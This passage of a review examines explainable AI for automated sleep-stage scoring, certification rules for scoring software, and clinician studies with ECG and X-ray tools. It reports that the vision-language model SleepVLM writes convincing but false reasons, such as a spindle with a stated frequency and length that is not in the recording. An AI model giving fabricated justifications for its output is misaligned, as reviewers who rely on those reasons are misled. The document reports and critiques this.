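Sandhu and colleagues call their measure "attribution fidelity", but it measures plausibility, because it compares the heatmap with the manual and not with what the network used. It may also give higher scores to methods that highlight large waves. Integrated Gradients, SHAP and DeepLIFT all multiply by the signal, so a large wave tends to get a large value, and the reference trace is also based on wave size. The researchers acknowledge this, and their results for N3, the stage with the largest waves, are consistent with it. Integrated Gradients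 scored 0.20 to 0.31 in the four Duke groups, while plain saliency, which doesn't multiply by the signal, scored slightly below zero in all four.

The heatmaps did not become steadily less plausible as apnea worsened. For N3, the correlation for Integrated Gradients fell from 0.31 in the group with the fewest breathing events to 0.22 in the group with the most, while the F1 score rose from 0.33 to 0.48, so the more plausible heatmaps came from the network that was worse at finding N3.

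Grad-CAM's heatmaps had almost no relationship to the expected frequency bands even in healthy adults, whose sleep the network scored well. This is partly because Grad-CAM produced only 718 values per epoch, which the researchers stretched to 3,000. Bose and colleagues used a different network in the stroke study, but their experts might have found many irrelevant highlights in anyone's recording, not just a stroke patient's.

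Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues, in *PhysioEx*, doubt that heatmaps of this kind suit sleep staging. Such methods work well for brief, distinct events such as epileptic seizures, but a sleep stage often depends on which frequencies dominate the epoch. The team favours explanations based on concepts from the scoring manual, such as delta waves or spindles. These are difficult to produce because most public recordings have labels for the stages but not for the concepts.

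### Expert rules and features

In *SLEEPER*, Al-Hussaini, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used software to detect the concepts because the labels were missing. They wrote 240 rules, such as "slow waves for more than 3 seconds in the central channels", and kept the 96 that best separated the stages. They built a prototype for each rule by summing a neural network's internal representations of all the training epochs that satisfied it. SLEEPER measures how closely a new epoch resembles each prototype and passes the results to a small decision tree.

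The technologist can follow the tree's decisions. In a published example, the tree first checks whether the epoch's similarity to the 3-second slow-wave prototype is at least 0.56, and then checks the epoch against a prototype for more than 12 seconds of slow waves in the frontal channels. Of the training epochs that passed both checks, 96% were N3.

The tree produces the score, so the explanation is faithful in that sense. But the tree checks whether an epoch resembles epochs with slow waves, not whether it contains them. An epoch with only 2 seconds of slow waves could pass the 3-second check because its network features are similar in other ways. A tree that used the rules directly scored 67.1% of epochs correctly, compared with 78.5% for SLEEPER. The extra 11 points came from information in the network that the names of the rules don't fully describe.

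Rule selection also removed every rule about spindles and chin muscle tone. SLEEPER's explanations therefore can't include a spindle as a reason for N2 or low muscle tone as a reason for REM, although a technologist would look for both.

*SERF* (Al-Hussaini and Mitchell, 2022) replaced the yes-or-no rules with measured features, including spindles, slow waves and the strength of each frequency band. These features correspond more directly to the manual, and one version of SERF uses spindles to help identify REM, where the manual requires their absence. But SERF's tree uses values derived by a linear formula from the network's internal representation, not the measurements themselves, so a technologist who checks a stated feature against the EEG may again find that it doesn't match. A tree using the real measurements reached 71.6%, nine points below SERF.

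### Learned waveforms

*WaveSleepNet* (Pei and Luo, 2024) learns its own prototypes from a single EEG channel. It divides its representation of the signal into short patches and calculates how similar each patch is to each prototype. A prototype's highest similarity shows whether its waveform is present, and its average similarity shows how much of the signal the waveform fills.

Suppose four patches have similarities of 0.1, 3.0, 0.2 and 0.1 to a spindle prototype. The highest value is 3.0 and the average is 0.85, as one would expect from a single short burst. If the similarities to an alpha prototype are all 2.0, the highest value and the average are both 2.0, because alpha continues throughout. The Korean technologist likewise distinguished patterns whose presence matters from those whose duration matters.

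To illustrate a prototype, the researchers find the training epoch with the closest match and blank out one part at a time. The part whose removal most reduces the match becomes the picture. This is better evidence of what the network responds to than a heatmap that nobody has tested by changing the signal. Sleep experts recognised spindles, K-complexes, delta, alpha and sawtooth waves, and traces of blinks and rapid eye movements in the pictures.

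A network can use recognisable waveforms but combine them differently from the scoring manual. WaveSleepNet uses delta waves as evidence for N2, possibly because a K-complex can look like a delta wave. It recognises N1 partly through a weak match to the alpha prototype. Pei and Luo also found that it sometimes confuses spindles with alpha waves, which overlap in frequency, and then scores N2 as N1. A technologist could catch that error quickly by looking at the waveform.

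### Typical and borderline epochs

Gagliardi and colleagues explain a stage by showing real epochs. They retrained XSleepNet, an existing staging network, so that its internal representations of epochs lie close together for the same stage and far apart for different stages. An epoch at the centre of the N2 group is a typical example, while one at the edge between N2 and N3 is a borderline example.

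They also used Integrated Gradients to show what distinguishes a borderline epoch from its neighbour across the boundary. Their typical N2 epoch had a K-complex and came from the middle of a run of N2, while their borderline epoch contained delta waves and came from a transition between N2 and N3.

This makes it easy to check whether the network has learned a sensible general pattern for N2. It is less useful for checking one score, because a similar epoch from another patient doesn't prove that the epoch on the screen was scored correctly. The researchers say the network's decisions make sense from a physician's perspective, but this appears to be their own reading of the examples.

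### Written reasons that cite the manual

In *SleepVLM*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model, which processes pictures and produces text, to give a sleep stage, the number of a scoring rule and a written reason. The model receives pictures of three consecutive epochs, each with six channels, and the AASM manual condensed to 15 rules.

With only the rules and no training on sleep recordings, the same model had a kappa of about zero. The researchers then trained it on about 5,000 epochs with full written reasons and on many more with only a stage and a rule. A larger language model had drafted the written reasons, and two experts had corrected them. After training, the model reached a kappa of 0.77 on 53 research recordings and 0.74 on 100 hospital patients, close to the best of 14 other models on both.

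A technologist rated 1,530 of the written reasons from 0 to 5 for factual accuracy, completeness and logic. The averages were between 4.0 and 4.2, or "good". But on the hospital recordings, 11% of the reasons scored only 1 for factual accuracy. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that with a single rater, they can't tell how far other technologists would agree.

The model's explanations can be convincing even when they are false. In one published error, it scored an N1 epoch as N2, citing a K-complex and a spindle. The K-complex was part of an arousal, so it did not count towards N2, and there was no spindle. The model still gave the spindle a frequency of 12 to 14 Hz and a length of 0.7 seconds, exactly as it had for a spindle in an epoch it scored correctly.

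Such details probably come more from the training text than from measurement. Each picture is 448 pixels wide and covers 30 seconds, so each second gets about 15 pixels. A spindle has 12 to 14 waves per second, which leaves about one pixel for each wave. The model might recognise a spindle as a thicker patch in the line, but it can't count the waves. Deng and colleagues list the loss of fine detail as a limitation.

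Their ratings measure whether the reasons match the picture and the rules, not whether the reasons determined the stage. In the published examples, the stage comes before the reason. If the model generates them in that order, the written reason can't have influenced the stage. Deng and colleagues also cite research on an older model, GPT-4V, which gave flawed reasoning for 35.5% of its correct answers to medical image questions.

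The published reasons are about 100 words long, even after shortening, and take about 25 seconds to read, so a technologist could read them only for a few doubtful epochs. The rule number alone would take a second or two to read and would often be enough to show where to look.

Other language models for sleep have somewhat different aims. *EEG-VLM* (2025) combines EEG images with step-by-step reasoning to predict the sleep stage. *SleepLM* describes a family of models trained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings with text captions, so people can search and describe sleep in ordinary language.

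### Accuracy costs and tests with clinicians

The table compares each explainable model with a black-box model on the same recordings. For SLEEPER and SERF, the black-box model is the researchers' own network. For the example-based method it is the original XSleepNet, and for the other two it is a strong competing model.

| Model | Accuracy | Black-box accuracy | What clinicians or other experts did |
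|---|---|---|---|
| SLEEPER | 78.5% | 82.4% | Suggested rules |
| SERF | 80.5% | 83.1% | Suggested features |
| WaveSleepNet | 82.5% | 83.9% | Named the learned waveforms |
| Example-based method | 81.5% | 83.9% | No role reported |
| SleepVLM | 81.2% | 81.8% | Wrote rules, corrected training text and rated the model's reasons |

The performance losses range from 0.6 to 3.9 percentage points but can be larger on other recordings. SERF trailed its own network by 5.2 points on a collection with fewer channels, which left it fewer features to use. Combining five WaveSleepNets closed the gap with the black-box model but gave the technologist five sets of prototypes to interpret.

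A loss of two or three points could be worthwhile if the explanations helped technologists correct more errors than the loss added. None of these experiments tested this, because no technologist used the explanations to review scores. Dai, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered AI in Sleep Health Management*, found 34 studies of how people use, judge or help design AI for sleep. Only six concerned deep-learning models for diagnosis, and that line of work had not reached real clinics.

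## Certified scoring software and the rules for reviewing it

Sleep laboratories use commercial scoring software on patients. In the United States, the manufacturer has to supply evidence that its software is accurate, and a qualified person has to check the scores. Neither the regulator nor the AASM requires the software to explain an individual score. A 2023 benchmark of one commercial program concluded that a thorough check of the sleep stages adds little. This may be because the software was already as good as a technologist, but the reviewers also left most of its clearest disagreements with human scorers unchanged.

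### Clearance for sale

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears scoring software through its 510(k) process, which requires the manufacturer to show that a new product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) objects on its *Autoscoring Certification Program* page that this process compares products but does not validate them, and that companies tend to rely on their own data, sometimes from small samples of routine cases. Its executive director told the trade magazine Sleep Review that companies' testing was "highly variable" and had no clear definition of acceptable performance.

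Two recent clearances show how much the results can vary. The FDA cleared DeepRESP v2.0, from the Icelandic company Nox Medical (FDA, 2025), and SOMNUM V3.0, from the Korean company Honeynaps (FDA, 2026). For each category in the reference scoring, the table gives the share of epochs or patients that the software put in the same category.

| Reference category | DeepRESP | SOMNUM |
|---|---|---|
| Wake | 92.8% | 93.6% |
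| N1 | 43.1% | 81.4% |
| N2 | 78.1% | 93.7% |
| N3 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| REM | 82.5% | 89.8% |
| Patients with 15 or more breathing events per hour | 71.9% | 98.3% |

The companies used different recordings and scorers, so the table doesn't prove that SOMNUM is better. But a laboratory can learn very little from FDA clearance about how often a program will find N1, or how many patients with significant sleep apnea it will miss.

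SOMNUM was tested against the majority vote of three technologists on 100 nights from four US sleep centres. Honeynaps warns that its figures exclude epochs without a majority and so may overstate performance in ambiguous cases. Only 2.1% of epochs had no majority, because that happens only when all three technologists choose different stages. If two chose N2 and one chose N3, the reference was N2. Most ambiguous epochs therefore probably stayed in the test, with one person's vote deciding the reference stage.

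High agreement rates can also hide missed events. Sleep Review's *FDA Clears AI Software for Subtype-Specific Sleep Apnea Classification* (2026) reports that SOMNUM agreed with the reference more than 97% of the time for every type of breathing event. For central apneas, in which the patient briefly makes no effort to breathe, agreement was 99.8%, even though SOMNUM found only 82% of them. The published results imply that only about 0.6% of epochs contained a central apnea, so a program that never reported one would still have agreed with the reference about 99.4% of the time.

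### What AASM certification adds

The AASM set up its own test because of these weaknesses. In a pilot that began in 2023, it had a panel of nine technologists and two physicians score over 100 recordings for sleep stages. It planned to install each program on an AASM computer, run it while the company watched by video call, and compare the results with the panel's. Three products took part: EnsoSleep, Philips's Sleepware G3 and SOMNOmedics' DOMINO.

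The full programme opened in 2026 and also covers arousals, breathing events and leg movements. This addresses a gap that Penzel and Salanitro pointed out in 2025, when certification left out the breathing events on which apnea diagnoses depend. The software must score more than 140 adult recordings, and the academy compares the results with those of 14 technologists. Companies can apply for all four parts or for any one of them. The only product currently listed is EnsoSleep v8.3, which holds full certification from October 2026 to October 2029.

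AASM's *Full PSG Autoscoring Certification Program* requires software to work from raw, unscored, full-night recordings. This is a good test of the software alone, but nobody reviews the scores during the test, so it can't show how long a review takes or how many errors a technologist would catch. The quality of the software's explanations doesn't affect whether it passes. The certification doesn't cover children, and the academy's certification page gives neither a pass mark nor EnsoSleep's results by stage, so a laboratory can't tell from it where a reviewer should check most carefully.

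### Who has to check, and how thoroughly

The academy also accredits about 2,300 sleep centres. AASM's *Standards for Accreditation* (2026) requires a credentialed technologist or a board-certified sleep specialist to have "verified and edited" any computer-assisted scoring before anyone interprets it. A board-certified specialist must then interpret the study or review someone else's interpretation, which includes looking at the raw signals. Breaking the second rule is immediate cause for losing accreditation, while a centre that breaks the first usually gets a chance to correct the problem.

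The standards don't define "verified". They require a stage for every epoch but don't explicitly require a person to look at each one, so it is unclear whether a technologist who reviews only the stretches marked as uncertain has complied.

Accredited laboratories also have to test their scorers. Every quarter, each technologist scores 200 consecutive epochs from each of three recordings, and the laboratory compares the results with a specialist's. Technologists can't see the specialist's scores or each other's, but the standard has no rule about whether they may start from the software's scores. Doing so could inflate their agreement with the specialist. A laboratory could prevent this by having the technologists and the specialist score by hand, and could then use the same 600 epochs to test its software.

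The FDA's documents are no more specific about how thorough the review must be. SOMNUM is for use under a physician's supervision, and all of DeepRESP's output is "subject to verification by a medical professional." RegDataLab's *510(k) K253390* reproduces nearly the same requirement from the FDA's definition of this class of software. The clearest instruction, which names a specific event to check, is that clinicians should manually review the central apneas scored by an earlier version of EnsoSleep.

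Some of DeepRESP's output is harder to verify. The program can estimate sleep stages from recordings without EEG, where a technologist has no spindles or slow waves to check. Nox Medical lists manual scoring as an alternative only for recordings with EEG. Without EEG, a reviewer could do little more than judge whether the stages look plausible beside the breathing and movement signals, so an explanation of what the software used might be more useful there than in ordinary polysomnography.

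The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring explanations. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, which generally include medical devices that need outside assessment, so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, stay alert to over-reliance and override the result. A company could probably satisfy this with clear instructions, confidence values and editable scores, without giving a reason for each epoch's score. These duties have been postponed until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

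### A commercial program in a Singapore hospital

*Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system* (Choo, Mok and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on what a full review adds. The researchers, some of whom worked for Neurobit, tested Neurobit PSG on recordings from 86 patients with suspected sleep disorders at Changi General Hospital. Neurobit had never used these recordings for training.

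One of five hospital technologists scored each night by hand, and a technologist at a US scoring company scored it independently. At least six months later, the hospital's technologists thoroughly reviewed the software's scores for the same nights. Scoring by hand took an average of 71 minutes, compared with 32 minutes for running the software and reviewing its scores.

According to Choo and colleagues, Malhotra, Younes and colleagues validated an older program, Michele, in 2013 by comparing it with computer-assisted manual scoring by ten experts at five laboratories. Michele matched the experts very well on the number of breathing events per hour but poorly on time in N3. In 2016, Younes and colleagues found that most disagreement between scorers came from epochs that have no clear stage, which limits how much editing can improve the scoring.

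### Reviewing the stages

The Singapore technologists changed 11.6% of the software's stages. Their changes raised agreement with the hospital's earlier manual scores from 79.6% to 82.2%, but lowered agreement with the US technologist from 79.6% to 78.4%. Choo and colleagues conclude that the review mainly moved the scores towards the hospital's scoring habits.

The reported kappa with the hospital's scores stayed at exactly 0.726 after the review, which is probably a mistake. At 79.6% agreement, a kappa of 0.726 implies chance agreement of about 0.26. If chance agreement stayed roughly the same, 82.2% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.76. The average kappa per patient did rise, from 0.695 to 0.740. The review therefore increased agreement with the hospital's scores more than the text suggests, although higher agreement doesn't make the scores more accurate.

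A better test uses only the epochs for which the hospital and the US technologist had independently chosen the same stage. The software matched them on 89.4% of these before the review and 89.8% after it. Choo and colleagues take this as further evidence that the software was already as good as the experts.

The same figures look worse when converted into epochs. The two manual scores agreed on about 68,500 epochs, and the software disagreed with both on about 7,300 of them. After a thorough review, about 7,000 of these disagreements remained. The hospital's technologists had scored those epochs differently from the software when working by hand, so many were presumably not hard to score. The reviewers may have accepted the software's stage because it was already on the screen, as the Korean technologists seem to have done. Some would also have changed their minds without any software, and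 a different colleague may have done the review. The technologists would have had to score the nights by hand a second time to separate these explanations.

Review did help with two measures that depend on very few epochs. Choo and colleagues measured agreement with the average of the two manual scores using the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when two sets of measurements match perfectly. With review, the ICC rose from 0.91 to 0.97 for the time taken to fall asleep and from 0.86 to 0.96 for the time from sleep onset to the first REM. One wrong epoch can change either measure by an hour while hardly affecting overall accuracy, so the researchers recommend quickly scanning the stages, concentrating on the first sleep and the first REM.

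### Reviewing arousals and breathing events

The review seemed to matter much more for events. An apnea is a near-complete stop in breathing, and a hypopnea is a partial reduction. In an obstructive apnea, the patient tries to breathe against a blocked airway. The apnea–hypopnea index (AHI) is the number of apneas and hypopneas per hour of sleep.

| ICC with the average of the two manual scores | Before review | After review |
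|---|---|---|
| Arousals | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Hypopneas | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Central apneas | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Obstructive apneas | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Drops in blood oxygen | 0.996 | 0.976 |
| AHI | 0.958 | 0.962 |

The AHI barely changed, even though agreement on hypopneas doubled. This can happen when the software labels an apnea as a hypopnea or the reverse, because correcting the label doesn't change the total. The review would therefore add little for a physician who only needs to know how severe the apnea is, but more for one who needs to know whether it is central or obstructive.

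Some of the improvement may again reflect the hospital's scoring habits. Before the review, the software's arousal counts had an ICC of 0.74 with the US technologist's counts but only 0.31 with the hospital's. The hospital's technologists then did the review, and their earlier counts made up half of the average in the table. Moving the software's counts towards the hospital's would raise the ICC even if the US technologist's counts were just as good. Choo and colleagues raise this objection to the staging review but not to the event review, and they don't report how the reviewed events compared with the US scores alone.

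They propose a thorough review of arousals and types of apnea, a quick scan of sleep stages and no review of oxygen drops. They expect this to take about 15 minutes but have not tested it.

### Validation or explanation

The Singapore result supports the view that laboratories need better validation more than better explanations. *SLEEPYLAND* makes the fullest case for this view. It attributes the slow adoption of staging software to unfair comparisons, poor performance on new data, bias and disagreement between scorers. It does not list missing explanations, although five of the ten Korean technologists named them as the main barrier.

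The researchers trained several models on the same large collection of recordings and combined their answers. On two sets of recordings not used in training, the combined answers agreed with the consensus of five experts more closely than the best individual expert did, with a macro-F1 of 85 against 81 for healthy people and 80 against 76 for people with apnea. An expert who freely edits such scores could easily reduce their agreement with the consensus.

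However, the combined model's macro-F1 ranged from 69 to 87 across 24 datasets, and models trained on a single dataset performed badly on others. Combining the models also did not stop performance from varying with patients' age, sex, breathing events and leg movements. One average accuracy figure is therefore not enough for a laboratory whose patients are older or sicker than most.

Penzel and Salanitro also want independent evaluation at many centres, but they are less willing to relax human review. They point out that laboratories differ in scoring habits, electrode placement and patients' medication, any of which can affect how well software performs, even if it did well elsewhere. They want automation to free technologists for work such as finding artefacts and guiding patients. They say the software should complement expert judgement until researchers have linked its scores to diagnosis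 and treatment.

Unusual patients are the best reason to keep checking the software's results. Bose and colleagues' network did well on typical sleepers but failed on stroke patients, and a certification test with few such patients would not reveal this kind of problem. Recording errors are another reason. Neurobit once received a recording with voltages in the wrong unit, microvolts instead of volts, and did not detect the error. Choo and colleagues say an expert would easily have caught it. To do so, the expert would need to look at the signal but would not need an explanation of the software's scoring.

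A spot check can find many failures of this kind. Suppose a technologist normally disagrees with the software on 20% of epochs, roughly as in Singapore, but on 45% for a patient like those in the stroke study. The technologist scores 30 random epochs without seeing the software's answers and reviews the whole night if ten or more differ. This would catch about 93% of the bad nights and send about 6% of the normal ones for an unnecessary full review. At five to ten seconds per epoch, the spot check would take two and a half to five minutes. It would almost certainly miss a single false REM epoch at the start of the night, so the technologist would still need to check sleep onset and the first REM separately.

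Spot checks only work if technologists can still score by hand. People who spend years correcting software may lose some of that skill, and new technologists may never fully acquire it. None of the sleep experiments described so far lasted long enough to measure this. Regular manual scoring, which the quarterly comparisons could provide, would address the problem more directly than explanations would.

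For routine staging of apnea patients, the evidence supports local validation, spot checks and careful review of the few epochs that matter most. Explanations have not yet been shown to help reviewers catch more staging errors. They could still be useful when a spot check fails and the technologist has to find out what went wrong, as one Korean technologist did with sweat artefacts.

### What the physician needs to know

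A technologist checks epochs, but a physician mostly uses numbers computed from hundreds of them. A physician deciding whether an AHI of 16 is really above 15 gets little help from a box around a spindle and needs to know how much the AHI might differ from manual scoring. In SOMNUM's tests, the limits of agreement for the AHI were about 3 events per hour in one direction and 4 in the other, so a reported 16 could easily correspond to 13 or 19 in manual scoring, though the same error would not matter at an AHI of 50.

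For suspected narcolepsy, the physician needs to see the first REM epoch. If the software finds REM ten minutes after sleep onset and the next REM comes at 80 minutes, the finding of early REM depends on whether that first epoch was scored correctly. The report could show the eye movements and muscle tone in that epoch and whether a technologist confirmed the scoring.

Specialists in accredited centres have to look at the raw data, so they can check some of the scoring themselves. The referring doctor, who receives the report, usually can't. The AASM standards require the report to state which option the laboratory used where the scoring manual allows a choice. They don't require it to state whether software scored the night, how many epochs a technologist changed or which events nobody reviewed. A laboratory could add this information in two or three lines.

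Almost no research has tested whether this information would help. The Korean, German and ScoreCraft experiments all tested technologists, and the Singapore benchmark measured only agreement between scores. Researchers could give physicians finished reports containing known scoring errors, with and without a note on what was uncertain and what a person had checked, and compare the diagnoses.

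## What clinicians ask of automated ECG and X-ray readings

Doctors also review software's answers when they read electrocardiograms (ECGs) and chest X-rays, but they usually make one diagnosis per case and have no single manual to base it on. UK doctors interviewed about ECGs cared more about accuracy than explanations, although they liked to see results marked on the trace. In X-ray experiments, physicians accepted more correct advice when the image was marked, but the evidence conflicts on whether marks also make wrong advice harder to reject. Some researchers argue that explaining a single answer can't reassure a clinician and that validation should do so instead. Their argument is weaker for sleep staging, to a degree that depends on the stage, because a technologist can check a marked waveform against a written rule.

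### Twenty-three UK doctors on ECG software

An ECG is a trace of the heart's electrical activity, and many machines print an automated reading above it. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 doctors, mostly from emergency medicine, cardiology, anaesthesia and critical care.

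Most of the clinicians distrusted the current automated readings. One called them "wildly inaccurate", and several had learned during training to ignore them. A junior doctor recalled being "terrified" when a machine reported a STEMI, a serious kind of heart attack, that the doctor could not find on the trace. The Korean technologists who delete automated scores lose only time, but an inexperienced doctor may be afraid to dismiss a warning of a heart attack.

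The doctors were more hopeful about future AI. Most said they didn't particularly need to understand how an algorithm reached its answer, as long as it was highly accurate. "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less," said an emergency doctor who already had too much to attend to.

This seems to contradict the Korean interviews, in which half of the technologists named missing explanations as the main barrier. Much of the difference may come from how Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues defined explainability, as fully comprehending every step by which an algorithm produces its output. The Korean technologists never asked for that. They wanted the software to point to waveforms. The ECG doctors also liked being shown where to look. Their interviewers showed them traces coloured by the QT interval, the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and recover, with cool colours for a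 normal interval and warm colours for a long one. The doctors preferred these traces to the readings they were used to.

The doctors made accuracy a condition, so they were imagining software they already trusted, whereas a doctor using today's machines has to work out whether the reading on the screen is wrong.

The clinicians disagreed about whether software should name a condition or only mark an abnormality. One pointed out that an algorithm given only the ECG lacks the patient's context, and that marking the abnormality leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. Another worried that highlighting one area would draw attention away from others. A trainee anaesthetist said that colouring part of the trace "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws", which is a concern when the conclusion is wrong.

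These are opinions about pictures from a convenience sample, collected by interviewers who were developing the algorithm that coloured the pictures. That algorithm followed explicit rules, and a neural network's heatmap may be much less dependable than its colouring. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* warns that slight noise in an ECG can move the highlights a long way without changing the diagnosis.

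### Boxes and typical examples on chest X-rays

A 2022 American experiment compared two kinds of explanation among 220 physicians, most of them still in training. They were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician opened eight chest X-rays and then saw advice supposedly from an AI. The advice was correct for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians received local explanations, which were boxes around the region the advice was based on. The others received global explanations, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's.

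| | Boxes (local) | Typical example (global) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy, correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy, wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Seconds spent on correct advice | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on wrong advice | 19.6 | 23.5 |

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites the experiment as showing better accuracy with local explanations. The improvement was significant when the advice was correct (P<.001) but not when it was wrong (P=.39), though the second comparison had only a third as many readings. With either kind of explanation, physicians were right on only about a quarter of the X-rays with wrong advice. Nobody saw advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations contributed to these errors.

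The researchers also measured "simple trust", meaning how quickly a physician agreed or disagreed with the advice. It was higher with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong, which the researchers interpret as reliance without verification. But physicians may also agree sooner because a box makes the advice easier to check. Finding a collapsed lung inside a box takes less time than comparing two X-rays. Fast agreement with wrong advice is harder to justify, but physicians with boxes did not accept significantly more wrong advice.

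When the advice was correct, boxes helped the non-radiologists only if the AI reported high confidence, and the radiologists only if it reported low confidence. The researchers had assigned the confidence values at random, so the non-radiologists were responding to a number unrelated to whether the advice was right.

Radiologists made all the explanations by hand, so the result shows the effect well-placed boxes can have. Software often places its marks less accurately. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that heatmaps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on X-rays.

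### Who benefits from arrows

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* showed 223 physicians some X-rays with an arrow pointing to the abnormality and some without. Arrows raised the accuracy of internal and emergency physicians by 5.7 percentage points (P=.04) and that of radiologists by 3.4 points (P=.12). The researchers conclude that non-experts benefited considerably, but their statistical model did not test whether the two gains differed. The radiologists also had less room to improve because they were already right about 90% of the time.

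"Expert" here refers to specialty, not years of work. The non-radiologists had slightly more years of experience on average, and years of experience had no significant effect on accuracy. The result therefore provides little evidence for or against Hwang and colleagues' expectation that junior technologists gain more from explanations than senior ones.

The advice was also always correct, and a physician's answer counted as accurate if it agreed with the advice. We therefore can't tell from the result whether the arrows helped physicians see the disease or merely persuaded them to agree.

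### Explanations beside wrong answers

A test with mammograms had more favourable results. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 examinations three times, unaided, then with AI ratings, then with ratings and heatmaps. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI rating before giving their own, they followed 36% of the false ratings without heatmaps and 18% with them. When they gave their own rating first, they followed 34% and 17%.

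The heatmaps came in the last round, at least a month after the previous one. By then the radiologists had seen every mammogram twice and may have learned to be wary of the AI. The false ratings were also unusual because the researchers had changed them by hand. If a heatmap still showed the evidence for the original rating, it could conflict with the false one and help radiologists notice the error. When software makes a mistake on its own, its heatmap may fit the mistake.

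*Fool Me Once?* (2024) found the opposite effect in another medical imaging task. Correct explanations misled people into agreeing with the AI when it was wrong. Boxes around real spindles in a missed N3 epoch could mislead a sleep technologist in the same way.

### Four differences between the jobs

| | Sleep staging | ECG | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per case | About 960 a night | Usually one overall reading | Usually one overall reading |
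| Time per decision | Typically 5–10 seconds, less for easy epochs | Very little in an emergency | About 20 seconds on the advice alone in the 2022 experiment |
| Written rules | One manual covers every epoch | Criteria for many findings, but not for the whole diagnosis | No rule that gives each image a diagnosis |
| Evidence the reviewer can see | The recording, which settles the stage | The trace and the patient | The image and the patient's history, sometimes without a definite answer |

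The number of decisions limits how many explanations a reviewer can read. If each epoch took the 19 seconds that physicians spent on advice with a box, a 960-epoch night would take about five hours. An X-ray tool can explain every case, but a staging tool can offer explanations that take longer than a glance for only a few epochs. The repetition does help a technologist learn a program's tendencies over a night. A doctor reading a single ECG doesn't have that chance, and would benefit more from a short note on the software's known weaknesses.

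The emergency doctors made clear that clinicians can be short of time to think even when they have only one decision to make. For them, as for technologists, a mark on the trace is more practical than a written explanation, which suits less hurried work. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that radiologists using a language model performed best when it gave step-by-step reasoning, which let them inspect the logic behind its suggestion.

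Written rules, such as the 6-second rule for N3, specify what a designer should mark and how much of it a reviewer should require. No comparable rule states how dense a shadow must be to count as pneumonia, so a box on an X-ray shows only where to look. *To explain or not to explain?* points out that where clinicians have no agreed truth, explanations would need a level of detail that may be unachievable. Some sleep epochs also lack an agreed stage despite the manual, and a tool should show that the stage of these epochs is open to dispute.

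A technologist with a full recording can see everything the staging rules mention, but a doctor making a diagnosis also has to consider symptoms and history, which the software may lack. An ECG tool should therefore separate its measurements from its conclusions, so that the doctor can accept a long QT interval and still reject the diagnosis. According to *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging*, physicians need to understand the basis for a diagnosis or prognosis, but not every step behind an output they can easily check visually, such as an outline of part of the heart. Staging from recordings without EEG is closer to diagnosis or prognosis.

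### The argument for relying on validation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that explanations of single predictions can't justify relying on them. Sune Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, sets out their argument and replies to it. (He is not the Holm who ran ScoreCraft.)

The first objection to heatmaps is that they show where the software found something important but not what it found. Suppose the heatmap on a chest X-ray is brightest over a shadow in the left lung. The clinician will probably assume the software responded to the shadow, although it may have responded to a tube lying across it. People tend to fill such gaps with what they already believe. The second objection is that most explanations are calculated separately after the prediction and may not reflect how the software reached it.

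Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers examine a system's overall behaviour, but for individual patients they want clinicians to rely on thorough validation in many populations. They argue that medicine already works this way with some drugs, which doctors prescribe because trials have shown that they work, even though nobody fully understands how.

Sune Holm replies that validation is not enough when a doctor and patient decide together. If an AI recommends removing both of a patient's breasts, she can't tell from its accuracy in other patients why this is better than the alternatives. That is a good argument about treatment decisions, but it matters little for sleep staging, because no patient has to choose between N2 and N3.

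Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that the first objection depends on the type of data. Unlike a pixel, a blood glucose value has meaning by itself, so a clinician can judge whether it is a sensible reason for a prediction. They also argue that developers need not choose between validation and explanation, since they should validate their systems in any case. Certification of sleep software already measures accuracy without considering explanations.

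By this reasoning, an EEG heatmap is open to the same objection as an X-ray heatmap, because the voltage at one instant means nothing on its own. A box labelled "spindle" is more like the glucose value, because the technologist can check whether there is a spindle in the marked signal.

### Where checking by eye is enough

The best reply for sleep staging comes from Fok and Weld (2023), who argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. In one of their examples, software classifies a maze as solvable and draws the route out. Anyone can check whether the route crosses a wall, so for a single decision it hardly matters whether the explanation reflects how the software reached its answer.

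Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people working with AI did better than either people or AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, they did better, but they did equally well without the explanations. This is at best suggestive evidence for medicine, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published, and the five successes came from tasks such as mazes and trivia questions.

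Their argument largely answers the second objection in sleep staging. If a box surrounds a real spindle, the technologist can treat the spindle as evidence whether or not the network used it. But verifying the spindle doesn't verify the stage. Fok and Weld describe a harder maze with three exits, where the task is to find the exit with the shortest route. Drawing one route doesn't show which exit that is, because the reader has to compare all three.

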